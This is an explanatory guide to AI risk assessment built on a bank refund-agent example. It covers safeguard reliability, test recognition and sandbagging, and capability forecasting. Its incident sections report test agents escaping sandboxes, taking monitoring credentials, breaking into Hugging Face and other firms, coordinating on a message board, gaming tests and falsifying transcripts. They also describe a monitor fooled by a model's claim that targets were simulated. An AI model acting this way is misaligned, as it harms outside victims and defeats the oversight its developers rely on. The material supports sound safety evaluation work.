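The calculations so far treat failures as random, but a fraudster looks for them. Suppose one wording in 100,000 persuades the agent to pay a false claim. The bank's 3,000 tests would have only a 3% chance of including such a wording, and in ordinary use such wordings would cost the bank about ten refunds a year. But a criminal group that tried 300,000 wordings would have a 95% chance of finding one that works. It could then use that wording for all 40,000 false claims in the bank's fraud scenario.

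A failed attack by skilled testers is better evidence against this danger than a larger random sample. Kaur counts a campaign of attacks as a single test, because each attempt builds on the last, but one such test can provide as much evidence as thousands of random ones. If a team would break 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of safe ones, its failure lowers the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that distinguishing failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% equally well would take about 4,400 clean random tests. If the team would break 85% of safe systems instead of 10%, its failure would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

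The bank's own guesses for its hired testers were 90% and 30%, so if they find nothing, the odds fall by a factor of seven. To measure the first percentage instead of guessing it, the bank would have to give the testers a system it knows is vulnerable. Kaur reports that developers often build such systems but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

Criminals also have more time than any team of testers, because they can keep trying for as long as the agent is in use. They can learn from one another, too. Anthropic expects its protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons to keep meeting its own industry-wide standard, but it declines to guarantee this against "continually adaptive attackers".

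Ordinary customers can also differ from the ones in the test. Suppose 2% of live requests involve a new type of account missing from the bank's records, and the agent gets 10% of them wrong. That alone would cause 2,000 wrong payments a year. The total could reach almost 3,000, above the bank's limit of 2,500, once we add the errors on other requests that 3,000 clean tests can't rule out. A test ten times as large, drawn from the same records, would not include the new account type either, but a pilot with real customers might.

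Kaur shows that a clean result sets no upper limit on failures among users who differ from the test set, unless the firm has some reason to think the two groups are alike. Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users. The test requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. They may still resemble real attacks, which their designers meant to imitate, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

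Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. It might follow its rules more carefully than it would in use, or perform below its real ability. Anthropic says it cannot make guarantees about a technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Neither Anthropic's policy nor Kaur's paper gives a rate for this, and a firm can't work one out from test scores alone, because a model performing below its ability may get the same score as one performing at its full ability.

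The bank would learn more precisely how the agent behaves in tests by running more of the same kind, but not whether it behaves that way with customers. If the agent infers that it is in a test and behaves in one particular way throughout, all 3,000 results depend on that single inference. Testers face a similar problem when they measure their methods on a model known to have a dangerous ability, because the model they are assessing may hold back when the known one does not.

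Test recognition mainly weakens the results that favour release, such as a clean record or a low score on a dangerous task. Bad results still show what a model can do. If the agent splits a refund to get around its payment limit during a test, the bank knows the agent can do so, and if a model completes a dangerous task, its developer knows the model can do it.

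## Counting safeguards and keeping the tests secure

Without further protection, the bank's agent would exceed both of the bank's limits, with an expected loss of $600,000 a year and a 5% chance of losing more than $5 million. The bank can still launch if safeguards bring both figures within those limits. To include a safeguard in the estimate, the bank has to know how much harm it prevents when it works and how often it fails.

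### Working out what risk remains

In the bank's worst scenario, criminals take $1 million a week for eight weeks. Suppose the bank adds a spending cap. Once refunds run $1 million above their usual total, the payment software blocks further payments by the agent until an employee has investigated. The bank loses $1 million if the cap works, because the fraud ends after a week, and $8 million if it fails.

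Say the cap fails in 10% of these frauds (an invented figure, like the rest of the bank's). The 5% chance of a fraud then splits into a 4.5% chance of losing $1 million and a 0.5% chance of losing $8 million. With the $200,000 of ordinary errors, the expected loss is

$200,000 + (4.5% × $1 million) + (0.5% × $8 million) = $285,000 a year.

This is within the $500,000 limit, and the 0.5% chance of losing over $5 million is within the 1% limit, so both thresholds hold.

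The cap reduces the loss from the fraud but doesn't make the fraud less likely. A safeguard that halved the likelihood without reducing the loss would help the bank less. The expected loss would fall to $400,000, but the bank would still have a 2.5% chance of losing $8 million.

The bank can also work out how reliable the cap has to be. The limit on expected loss would hold even if the cap failed in 71% of frauds, but the limit on disasters allows it to fail in only 20%. By the rule of three, about 15 trials without a failure, run on a copy of the payment software, would show that the failure rate is below 20%. The cap will also delay refunds to honest customers if an airline collapses and thousands of them claim in the same week.

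### Evidence that a safeguard works

When a firm counts a safeguard in its risk assessment, it should use a failure rate it has measured on the system as it will run in deployment. The table shows what kind of evidence to look for and how each safeguard usually fails.

| Safeguard | Evidence that it works | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on permissions and spending | Testers tell the agent to exceed the limit, and the software blocks it | The agent gets the same result through another service, or staff raise the limit after false alarms |
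| Refusals by the model | The model turns down a wide range of improper requests | The model mistakes an improper request for a proper one |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | The filter blocks most known bad cases and few honest ones | Staff switch it off because it blocks too much real work |
| Human approval | Reviewers working at normal speed reject planted errors | Reviewers grow used to approving |
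| Monitoring | Someone stops a planted incident quickly | An alert arrives and nobody acts on it |
| Rollback to an earlier version | Staff restore the old version in a timed rehearsal | The harm has already happened, or the old version has the same flaw |
| Protection of model weights | Hired attackers fail to copy the weights | The firm overlooks a copy or an old account |

Anthropic measured several of its safeguards on real incidents in which some of its models had broken into outside companies' systems during security tests. It ran the records of three incidents through filters it normally applies to its released models. Based only on the models' actions, each filter flagged more than 40% of the steps in every incident, and one flagged step is enough to end a session. But Anthropic does not use these filters in security tests, because they would flag too much of the intended work.

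Another safeguard checks each of an agent's actions before it runs. It would have blocked 66% of the actions in one incident, 55% in a second and 7% in a third, so the average of 43% would be a poor guide to any of them. Anthropic suggests that the third attack looked unusually like an ordinary security exercise, which the safeguard has instructions to allow.

Whether a model refuses depends on how it interprets its situation. In the most serious of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the record and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model stopped only if the evidence was unambiguous. A refusal rate measured on obvious cases will therefore overstate how often the model refuses in doubtful ones. The bank's agent might refuse every plainly false claim but still pay false claims that look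 plausible.

Human approval has worked as a safeguard in at least one case. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an agent under test that submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, but AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors about faulty training tasks, which then stayed in use for longer than they should have.

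Firms can show that their monitoring detects some misuse by listing what it caught. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud and cyberattacks. To estimate the share of misuse that such a list leaves out, a firm has to plant its own test cases, as it would to check a grader.

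Rollback works best before a model is in use. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that a model was learning to game its rewards, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. The bank could restore last month's version of its agent just as easily, but it would still have to recover any money the faulty version had paid out.

Protecting the weights matters more to a developer than to the bank, which never holds them. A thief with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, so a single theft disables several safeguards at once. Keeping track of every copy is difficult. After one of its research models had attacked outside systems, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all versions in that family and locked their weights by 23 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, it found and shut down another version on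 29 July.

### Why failure rates can't simply be multiplied

The bank's 0.5% chance of a disaster is the product of four estimated probabilities: that someone makes a serious attempt, that the trick works, that staff miss the fraud, and that the cap fails.

0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.5%

This is correct only if the cap fails 10% of the time on the frauds that staff missed. It may fail more often on those, because whatever hid the fraud from staff may also keep the cap from stopping it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

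Suppose the staff and the cap both rely on the same payment log. Out of every 100 frauds in which a trick works, the log is wrong in 16, so the staff see nothing unusual and the cap doesn't trigger. In another 24 the log is right and the staff overlook the fraud, but the cap stops it. In the remaining 60 the staff notice early. The cap therefore fails in 16 of the 40 frauds that the staff miss, or 40%. The expected loss becomes

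$200,000 + (3% × $1 million) + (2% × $8 million) = $390,000 a year.

The average loss is still well within its limit because the cap saves $7 million in three out of five of these frauds. But the chance of losing over $5 million is now 2%, twice what the bank allows. That chance depends only on the cases where every safeguard fails at once, and a shared cause makes those cases more common.

The bank could easily miss this. If it tested the two safeguards separately, it would find that staff miss 40% of frauds and that the cap fails in 16%. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.8% chance of a disaster, which is within the limit and less than half the true figure.

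A firm that knows only the separate rates can still work out the worst case. Two safeguards can't both fail more often than the better one fails alone. If the cap fails in 10% of all frauds where a trick works, the chance of a disaster is at most

0.5 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 1.25% a year,

which is over the limit. The bank then has two ways to pass. It can show that the failures are largely separate, or it can show that the cap fails in less than 8% of frauds, which would take just under 40 clean trials that resemble real ones. It could also remove the shared cause by having the cap count money leaving the bank's account instead of entries in the log. A third safeguard that read the same log would add almost nothing.

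Anthropic found a common cause of failure in its own monitoring. It uses an AI model to review its other models' actions and written reasoning. In one incident, Mythos 5 had written that the systems it was attacking were simulated. The monitor treated the attack as permitted and flagged only about 1% of the actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. But removing the reasoning would make the monitor worse in other cases. In another incident, the monitor would have caught the model only because it had written that it was causing harm, since the actions alone did not trigger the monitor. A firm could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, though this would produce more false alarms.

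Multiplying the effects of two OpenAI safeguards could overstate their combined protection. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its coding product could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level. Separately, a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each record it was given. But those records came from models running without the product's instructions, and the few attacks that still occur with the instructions in place may be harder for the reviewer to recognise.

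OpenAI now recommends several overlapping, independent safeguards for each security objective and assumes that a capable model may attack the safeguards themselves. That assumption comes from an incident on 19 July, when agents in OpenAI's research systems obtained credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool.

### Tests that reached real systems

Developers often switch safeguards off to measure a model's full ability, so a model may have the fewest protections when its developer knows least about it. In 2026, models being tested at three organisations took harmful actions against outsiders.

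OpenAI was testing its model GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not plan to release on ExploitGym, which measures whether models can find and exploit software flaws. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from a shared internal service that was connected to the internet. Until early July, many of them used the same credential for that service. Agents exploited flaws in the service to get online. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

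OpenAI had received warnings for weeks. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages on the shared service and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the service crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the people who led the response in July did not know about the message board. They rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

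Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July, after an alert the day before. By then, nine days had passed since the break-in began and almost two months since agents first got online through the service.

METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 7% of the transcripts examined contained small falsified passages. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had altered the logs that its graders and monitors use. A firm should still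 keep its main record of a test where the agent can't change it. The investigators had six days on site and did not examine OpenAI's response or its planned fixes, so the evidence for those comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI removed the package service from the affected research environment and now requires two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work. It also now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, whereas in June they let the test continue. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI used the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour, and the next incident may look different.

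The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had broken into the systems of three organisations from test environments run by a partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding between the two firms. In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which was public for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's systems.

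Anthropic found these three incidents on 24 July, though the earliest dated from April. Neither of the two victims it had reached had noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as severe. Anthropic therefore could not have inferred from the months without complaints that its tests were safe.

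Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes evaluations with complex environments and a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, both of which make it easier to overlook a setting. CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular had given the models internet access "unintentionally".

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. The open network made Anthropic's instructions false, which gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. One mistake therefore weakened two safeguards, the isolation of the test and the models' restraint.

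Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. Before resuming them, it added a live monitor that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence.

The third organisation, AISI, had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations over about three days. AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed for the test, but its general security monitoring detected unusual outbound data on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access.

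A model tested in complete isolation may do worse because it lacks online tools that a real attacker would have. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for a realistic test. A firm can often compromise by allowing access only to the few destinations the task requires, as long as it also checks what those destinations can reach.

### Checks before a test begins

Anthropic now asks outside organisations to follow a set of practices if they test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. A deploying firm could adapt five checks from these practices and OpenAI's new rules.

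1. Isolation. List everything the agent can reach, including services that can themselves reach the internet, and confirm the settings before every run. Anthropic also asks testers to have the model try to escape first, offline and under close supervision. The bank should use a copy of its payment software that can't move real money. If it accidentally connected its 3,000 test requests to the live system and the agent paid them all, it would lose $600,000, more than its limit on expected loss for a whole year.
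2. Credentials. Give each run its own password, which works only on test systems and expires when the run ends. Keep the keys that give access to the model outside the test environment. Search the environment for old passwords too, since agents at OpenAI reused material left over from earlier attacks.
3. Task and scope. Confirm that the task has a legitimate solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, yet these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. State limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access, which may turn out to be false.
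4. Live monitoring. Watch the agent's actions and network traffic during the run, and stage a harmless violation beforehand to check that the alarm reaches someone.
5. Authority to stop. Name one person on duty for each run, and a deputy, who can end it without asking permission and has practised doing so. Decide in advance that the run stops if neither of them responds to an alert or can explain it within a set time. At the bank, this person also needs to be able to freeze payments, because stopping the agent won't stop a transfer that is already in progress.

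## Predicting what an untested model will be able to do

The bank has tested one version of its agent, but its supplier will probably replace the underlying model within months. The bank therefore has to decide whether to build its refund service around a model that nobody can test yet. A developer has a similar problem during training. If it starts work on safeguards only after the model is finished, it may have a dangerous model without safeguards for months. Both firms need to forecast what the next model will be able to do.

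### Forecasting loss and test scores

The most predictable quantity is a language model's loss, which customers never see. Loss measures how well the model predicts text, which is what it learns to do in pretraining. To calculate it, developers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability p that it assigns to each correct word (or part of a word). The loss is the average of −ln(p). A model that always gave the correct word a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

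Loss falls predictably as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power, as Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*. It follows a power law, which in its simplest form means that each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by the same percentage. Suppose three small training runs, each ten times larger than the last, have losses of 3.00, 2.70 and 2.43. Each step cuts the loss by 10%, so for a run a hundred times larger than the third, the developer would predict

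2.43 × 0.9<sup>2</sup> = 1.97.

A developer can't tell from a loss of 1.97 whether the model can write a working cyberattack, so forecasting abilities requires linking loss to test scores. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) trains a series of small models, then fits one curve to predict their loss on a particular task from their size and amount of training data, and another to predict their accuracy from that loss. The predictions for two larger models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, were within 2 percentage points on four tests but off by an average of about 7 points on four others. The larger models had not yet been through the last stage of pretraining or the later training that turns a model into a product.

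Outsiders rarely know a model's loss. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods that instead start from either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Two of the methods predict a benchmark score directly. The other four first predict a measure of general ability, then use an S-shaped curve to convert it into a benchmark score. The paper tests the methods on 38 existing models by predicting the scores of newer models from those of older ones. The table shows the typical error for leading models, in percentage points.

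| Starting point | Direct to the benchmark score | Through ratings by human users | Through a combined score on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date probably predicts capabilities well because it reflects better training methods as well as greater computing power. Outsiders can also be badly wrong about computing power. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, far less than outsiders had estimated.

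An error of 9.5 points matters a lot near a threshold. If a developer forecasts a score of 45% and its capability threshold is 50%, the model has about a 30% chance of crossing it, assuming errors follow a bell curve. These error figures are also uncertain because they come from only a few leading models.

Pimpale and colleagues used the method based on user ratings to forecast scores for January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems. They predicted 54% for agents with a simple set-up and 87% for agents with the best available one. Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the higher forecast was slightly too high. The choice of set-up made a much larger difference than this error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, solved about 33% of the problems with the team's simple tools and 62% with the best public ones. A developer that forecasts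 from scores obtained with a weak set-up will therefore forecast too low, even if its curve fits those scores well.

### Extrapolating a trend

METR introduced a measure of ability that is not capped at 100% in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would take to do the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate, such as 50%. METR found that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about a later update, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models from 2024 onwards.

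Suppose a developer's best model can do one-hour tasks and the developer's risk threshold is eight-hour tasks. Reaching the threshold would take three doublings, or 21 months at the old rate and 10.5 months at the new one. If the developer had planned its safeguards around the old rate, they would be almost a year late.

Trends in other measures have changed too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that progress roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024, but at Anthropic only in late 2025. If so, a forecast that Anthropic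 extrapolated from its own record in mid-2025 could have been wrong within months.

Even loss has departed from its trend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, covers 13 OpenAI models that the company tested on a fixed sample of its own code. From 2022 until early 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Over nine months from February, loss would fall by 0.017 at the old rate and 0.117 at the new one. The difference is equal to more than four years of progress at the old rate.

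People disagree about what caused the rapid fall. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up. If AI is instead speeding up OpenAI's research, the fall could continue. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the change comes from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that the sample of code was small, as OpenAI admits.

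Thirteen data points can't settle which rate is right, but a developer can make a forecast at each rate and see whether they lead to different decisions. If both forecasts show that the next model will need stronger safeguards, the developer should start building them without waiting to find out. It should also allow for error in the forecasts' starting point. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, another METR publication, that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

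### Testing early versions and asking forecasters

A developer can replace part of the forecast with a test by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If a checkpoint can already complete a dangerous task, the developer knows about the problem weeks before training ends. The developer learns much less from a failure, because the model will keep improving and a raw checkpoint may fail only because it hasn't yet learned to follow instructions or use tools. Briefly training the checkpoint in those skills first makes the test fairer. A developer using a new design can also train a small version first. If that version is unexpectedly good for its size, the full model may bring a large jump in capability.

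Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of one task, can reveal abilities that are about to appear. A small model may do no better than chance on a task but improve quickly when fine-tuned on some examples. The developer fine-tunes models of several sizes on varying numbers of examples, notes the loss at which scores start to rise, and estimates where the rise would start with no examples. Charlie Snell and colleagues reported in 2024 that the method could sometimes predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power, which might cover the next model but probably not the one after it.

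Human forecasters can consider factors that are absent from past data, such as a training method that a developer has just begun to use, but their predictions have sometimes been far off. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, in June 2022. They expected about 13%, but the best model scored 50%. The forecasters were not AI specialists, so specialists might have done better, but a firm would be unwise to assume so without checking its own specialists' past forecasts. It can do this with little effort by asking them to predict the results of every test before it is run.

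### Why abilities can appear suddenly

In July 2025, when Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI had revised the tier since its launch, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the revision is very unlikely to explain most of a 90-point rise.

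Steady improvement can produce this kind of leap if a task has many steps. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and a model has the same independent chance p of completing each one. Its chance of completing the attack is p<sup>20</sup>.

| Chance of completing each step | −ln(p) for each step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 12% |
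| 95% | 0.05 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 82% |

The third column in this example is e<sup>−20 × loss</sup>, using the loss from the second column. A small, smooth fall in loss therefore takes the model from almost certain failure to probable success.

Researchers have argued for years about whether such jumps are real. Sceptics point out that scoring methods can create them. If testers gave credit for each step, the same model would appear to improve gradually from 80% to 99%. Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect. If the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 32% to 34% while the most likely wrong answer stays at 33%, its score on that question goes from zero to full marks. To predict when that will happen, a developer has to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one.

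Risk estimates should use success on the whole task, because a 20-step attack does its victim no harm if the last step fails. Success measured this way can rise suddenly. Developers should also record partial credit because, as the sceptics rightly argue, it makes many of these jumps easier to predict.

However, scoring can't explain every jump. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for succeeding at practice tasks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on this later stage. Faisal reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

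| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores less than o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound, but not an upper bound, on what a model can do. A perfect forecast of loss would therefore have missed the main improvement in these models. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training.

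### Setting early-warning levels

A firm can allow for poor forecasts by acting before a model reaches its threshold. It sets an early-warning level low enough that, once a model reaches it, there is still time to prepare. For time horizons, the calculation is

warning level = threshold ÷ 2<sup>(time needed ÷ doubling time)</sup>.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for developers, offers a cyberattack threshold that fits this formula. A model reaches it by solving half of the challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A developer that needs seven months to build the matching safeguards should set the warning level at four hours if time horizons double every seven months, or at two hours if they double every 3.5 months. If it tests only every 3.5 months, it might notice up to 3.5 months late that a model has crossed the warning level, so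 at the faster rate it would need to set the level at one hour. Progress in cybersecurity may also differ from the general trend, which is another reason to set the level low.

Developers need to set especially low warning levels for percentage scores. If the best FrontierMath score had risen along a smooth S-shaped curve from 5% to 97.6% over those 14 months, it would have gone from 20% to 80% in about six months. A developer with a warning level of 50% would have had about three months before the score reached 80%.

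In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers adopt common safety limits on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor their models has reached a set milestone. Loss is hard to inflate or saturate, but a limit of 0.89 on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's further worry that developers would respond to a loss limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Kaplan would combine a score for finished models with tests of whether they can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

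Developers also need to decide when to retest. METR's template suggests quick tests each time effective compute doubles. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better training methods, so a run that uses the same number of chips twice as efficiently counts as a doubling. The template also calls for tests after each stage of later training and before the model gets new tools or new groups of users. Testing on a schedule based only on pretraining would have missed the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Anthropic uses a looser trigger. It publishes a new risk analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, but it doesn't define a minimum difference.

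Anthropic also admits it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed its thresholds. For automated research, it says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. This would be useful, since a developer is more likely to act on a warning if the first response is manageable.

The bank can use the same approach on a smaller scale. Suppose the last three versions of its agent made wrong payments in 1.2%, 0.8% and 0.5% of requests before the automatic check. The bank might expect about 0.3% from the next version, but it should also find out now whether the check could stop 90% of wrong payments, in case the rate turns out to be 1%. It could also use the payment software to cap total refunds per customer before a new version learns to split payments.

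### Timeline estimates under the EU code

The EU's *Code of Practice* requires developers that sign it to estimate, for each systemic risk with measurable tiers, when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and forecasts made jointly with other developers. Developers must also explain their assumptions and uncertainties, and outline the safeguards that each tier would require.

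METR's template has blanks for the dates by which the developer sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a model will have exceeded the next tier. These forecasts can later be scored against what happened. If models regularly exceed the next tier before the 10% date, the developer is predicting progress that is too slow and should make its next forecasts earlier. The code supports this by including the past accuracy of similar assessments among the things a safety margin should take into account.

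Outsiders may not be able to score the estimates, however. The developer sends them to the EU's AI Office as part of its safety framework, but it has to publish only a summary of the framework, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary can leave out sensitive commercial information, which might well include the date of the next big model. Publishing the estimates in full would give other firms more time to prepare, and would make it harder for the developer to ignore the ones that turned out wrong.

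### When a model counts as "similarly safe or safer"

A developer may avoid some of this work if a new model closely resembles one it has already assessed. The code allows it to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a given risk if three conditions are met. First, the developer doesn't foresee any materially different risk scenarios. Second, the new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. Third, the developer knows of no other reason to expect a material increase in risk, such as a change in the model's behaviour or safeguards.

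The reference model must normally have been through a full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The developer must also know enough about how the reference model works, which is easy for its own models and much harder for a competitor's. Models released before the code's safety chapter came out in July 2025 can serve as references without a full assessment, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think their risks unacceptable. That exception is convenient but weak, since there may be no such grounds only because nobody has examined the model closely.

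A developer whose model has this status for a systemic risk does not have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. These exemptions are sensible for a slightly smaller version of an assessed model with the same safeguards, because repeating every test would take time away from models that need it more.

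The inference can fail if the benchmarks are saturated or if the developer compares the wrong quantity. For example, it would be a mistake to treat GPT-4o and o3 as equally capable because their loss is similar. New tools, longer reasoning time or wider access can create new risk scenarios even if the model has not changed. A quick benchmark of ability also can't detect a change in the model's tendencies, such as a greater tendency to break rules to finish a task. Under the code, developers should leave a wide safety margin for uncertainty in these comparisons.

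If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because of a serious incident, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Six months is a long time given how quickly AI is progressing. A developer can reduce the delay by keeping a list of the models that rely on each reference and retesting the most widely used models first.

A deploying firm has to be even more careful with this shortcut. The code allows it on the assumption that a less capable model is usually less dangerous. That is reasonable for weapons and cyberattacks, but a less capable model may be riskier for handling refunds. Suppose the bank's supplier offers a cheaper model that scores slightly lower on every general benchmark. It might be worse at planning a cyberattack and worse at spotting a forged receipt. If its error rate after the automatic check rose from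 0.1% to 0.3%, the bank would make 3,000 wrong payments a year and exceed its limit of 2,500. The bank should rerun its own refund tests on the cheaper model, even if the developer has good reason to skip some of the tests for catastrophic risks.

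## Reasoning about risks that cannot be tested in advance

The bank can rerun its refund tests on every new model, but some harms won't show up in any test. A developer can't stage an epidemic to find out whether its model would help cause one. Both firms still have to decide whether to deploy, so they need ways to reason about harms they can't measure beforehand.

### Why some risks resist testing

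| Why testing falls short | Example | What the firm can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is too rare | Once in ten million requests, the agent empties a customer's account | Limit the largest possible loss |
| Staging it would be too dangerous | A model helps someone make and use a weapon | Test harmless steps, and compare with similar technologies |
| It depends on real users or other systems | A shop's AI agent and the bank's agent keep triggering refunds from each other | Release in stages |
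| It appears slowly | Staff who no longer handle refunds forget how to spot a forged receipt | Watch for early signs, and keep the old system ready |
| Nobody has imagined it | None, by definition | Imagine that the project has failed and ask why, and limit what the agent can reach |

By the rule of three, ruling out a harm that occurs once in ten million requests would take 30 million tests without that harm occurring, which is equal to thirty years of the bank's requests.

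Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers often evaluate controls on a model's behaviour in brief interactions, while the most severe risks build up gradually. They cite a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. The teenager's separate chats with ChatGPT over several months contained harmful advice and 1,275 mentions of suicide. A test of single conversations could easily have missed the pattern.

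In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but can't assign them probabilities. According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), advanced AI also brings "radical uncertainty", in which nobody can conceive of all the relevant events. A bank that deploys an AI agent can plan for a fraud of unknown probability, but it can prepare for events nobody has thought of only through general protections, such as limits on the agent's access to money and data and a quick way to switch it off.

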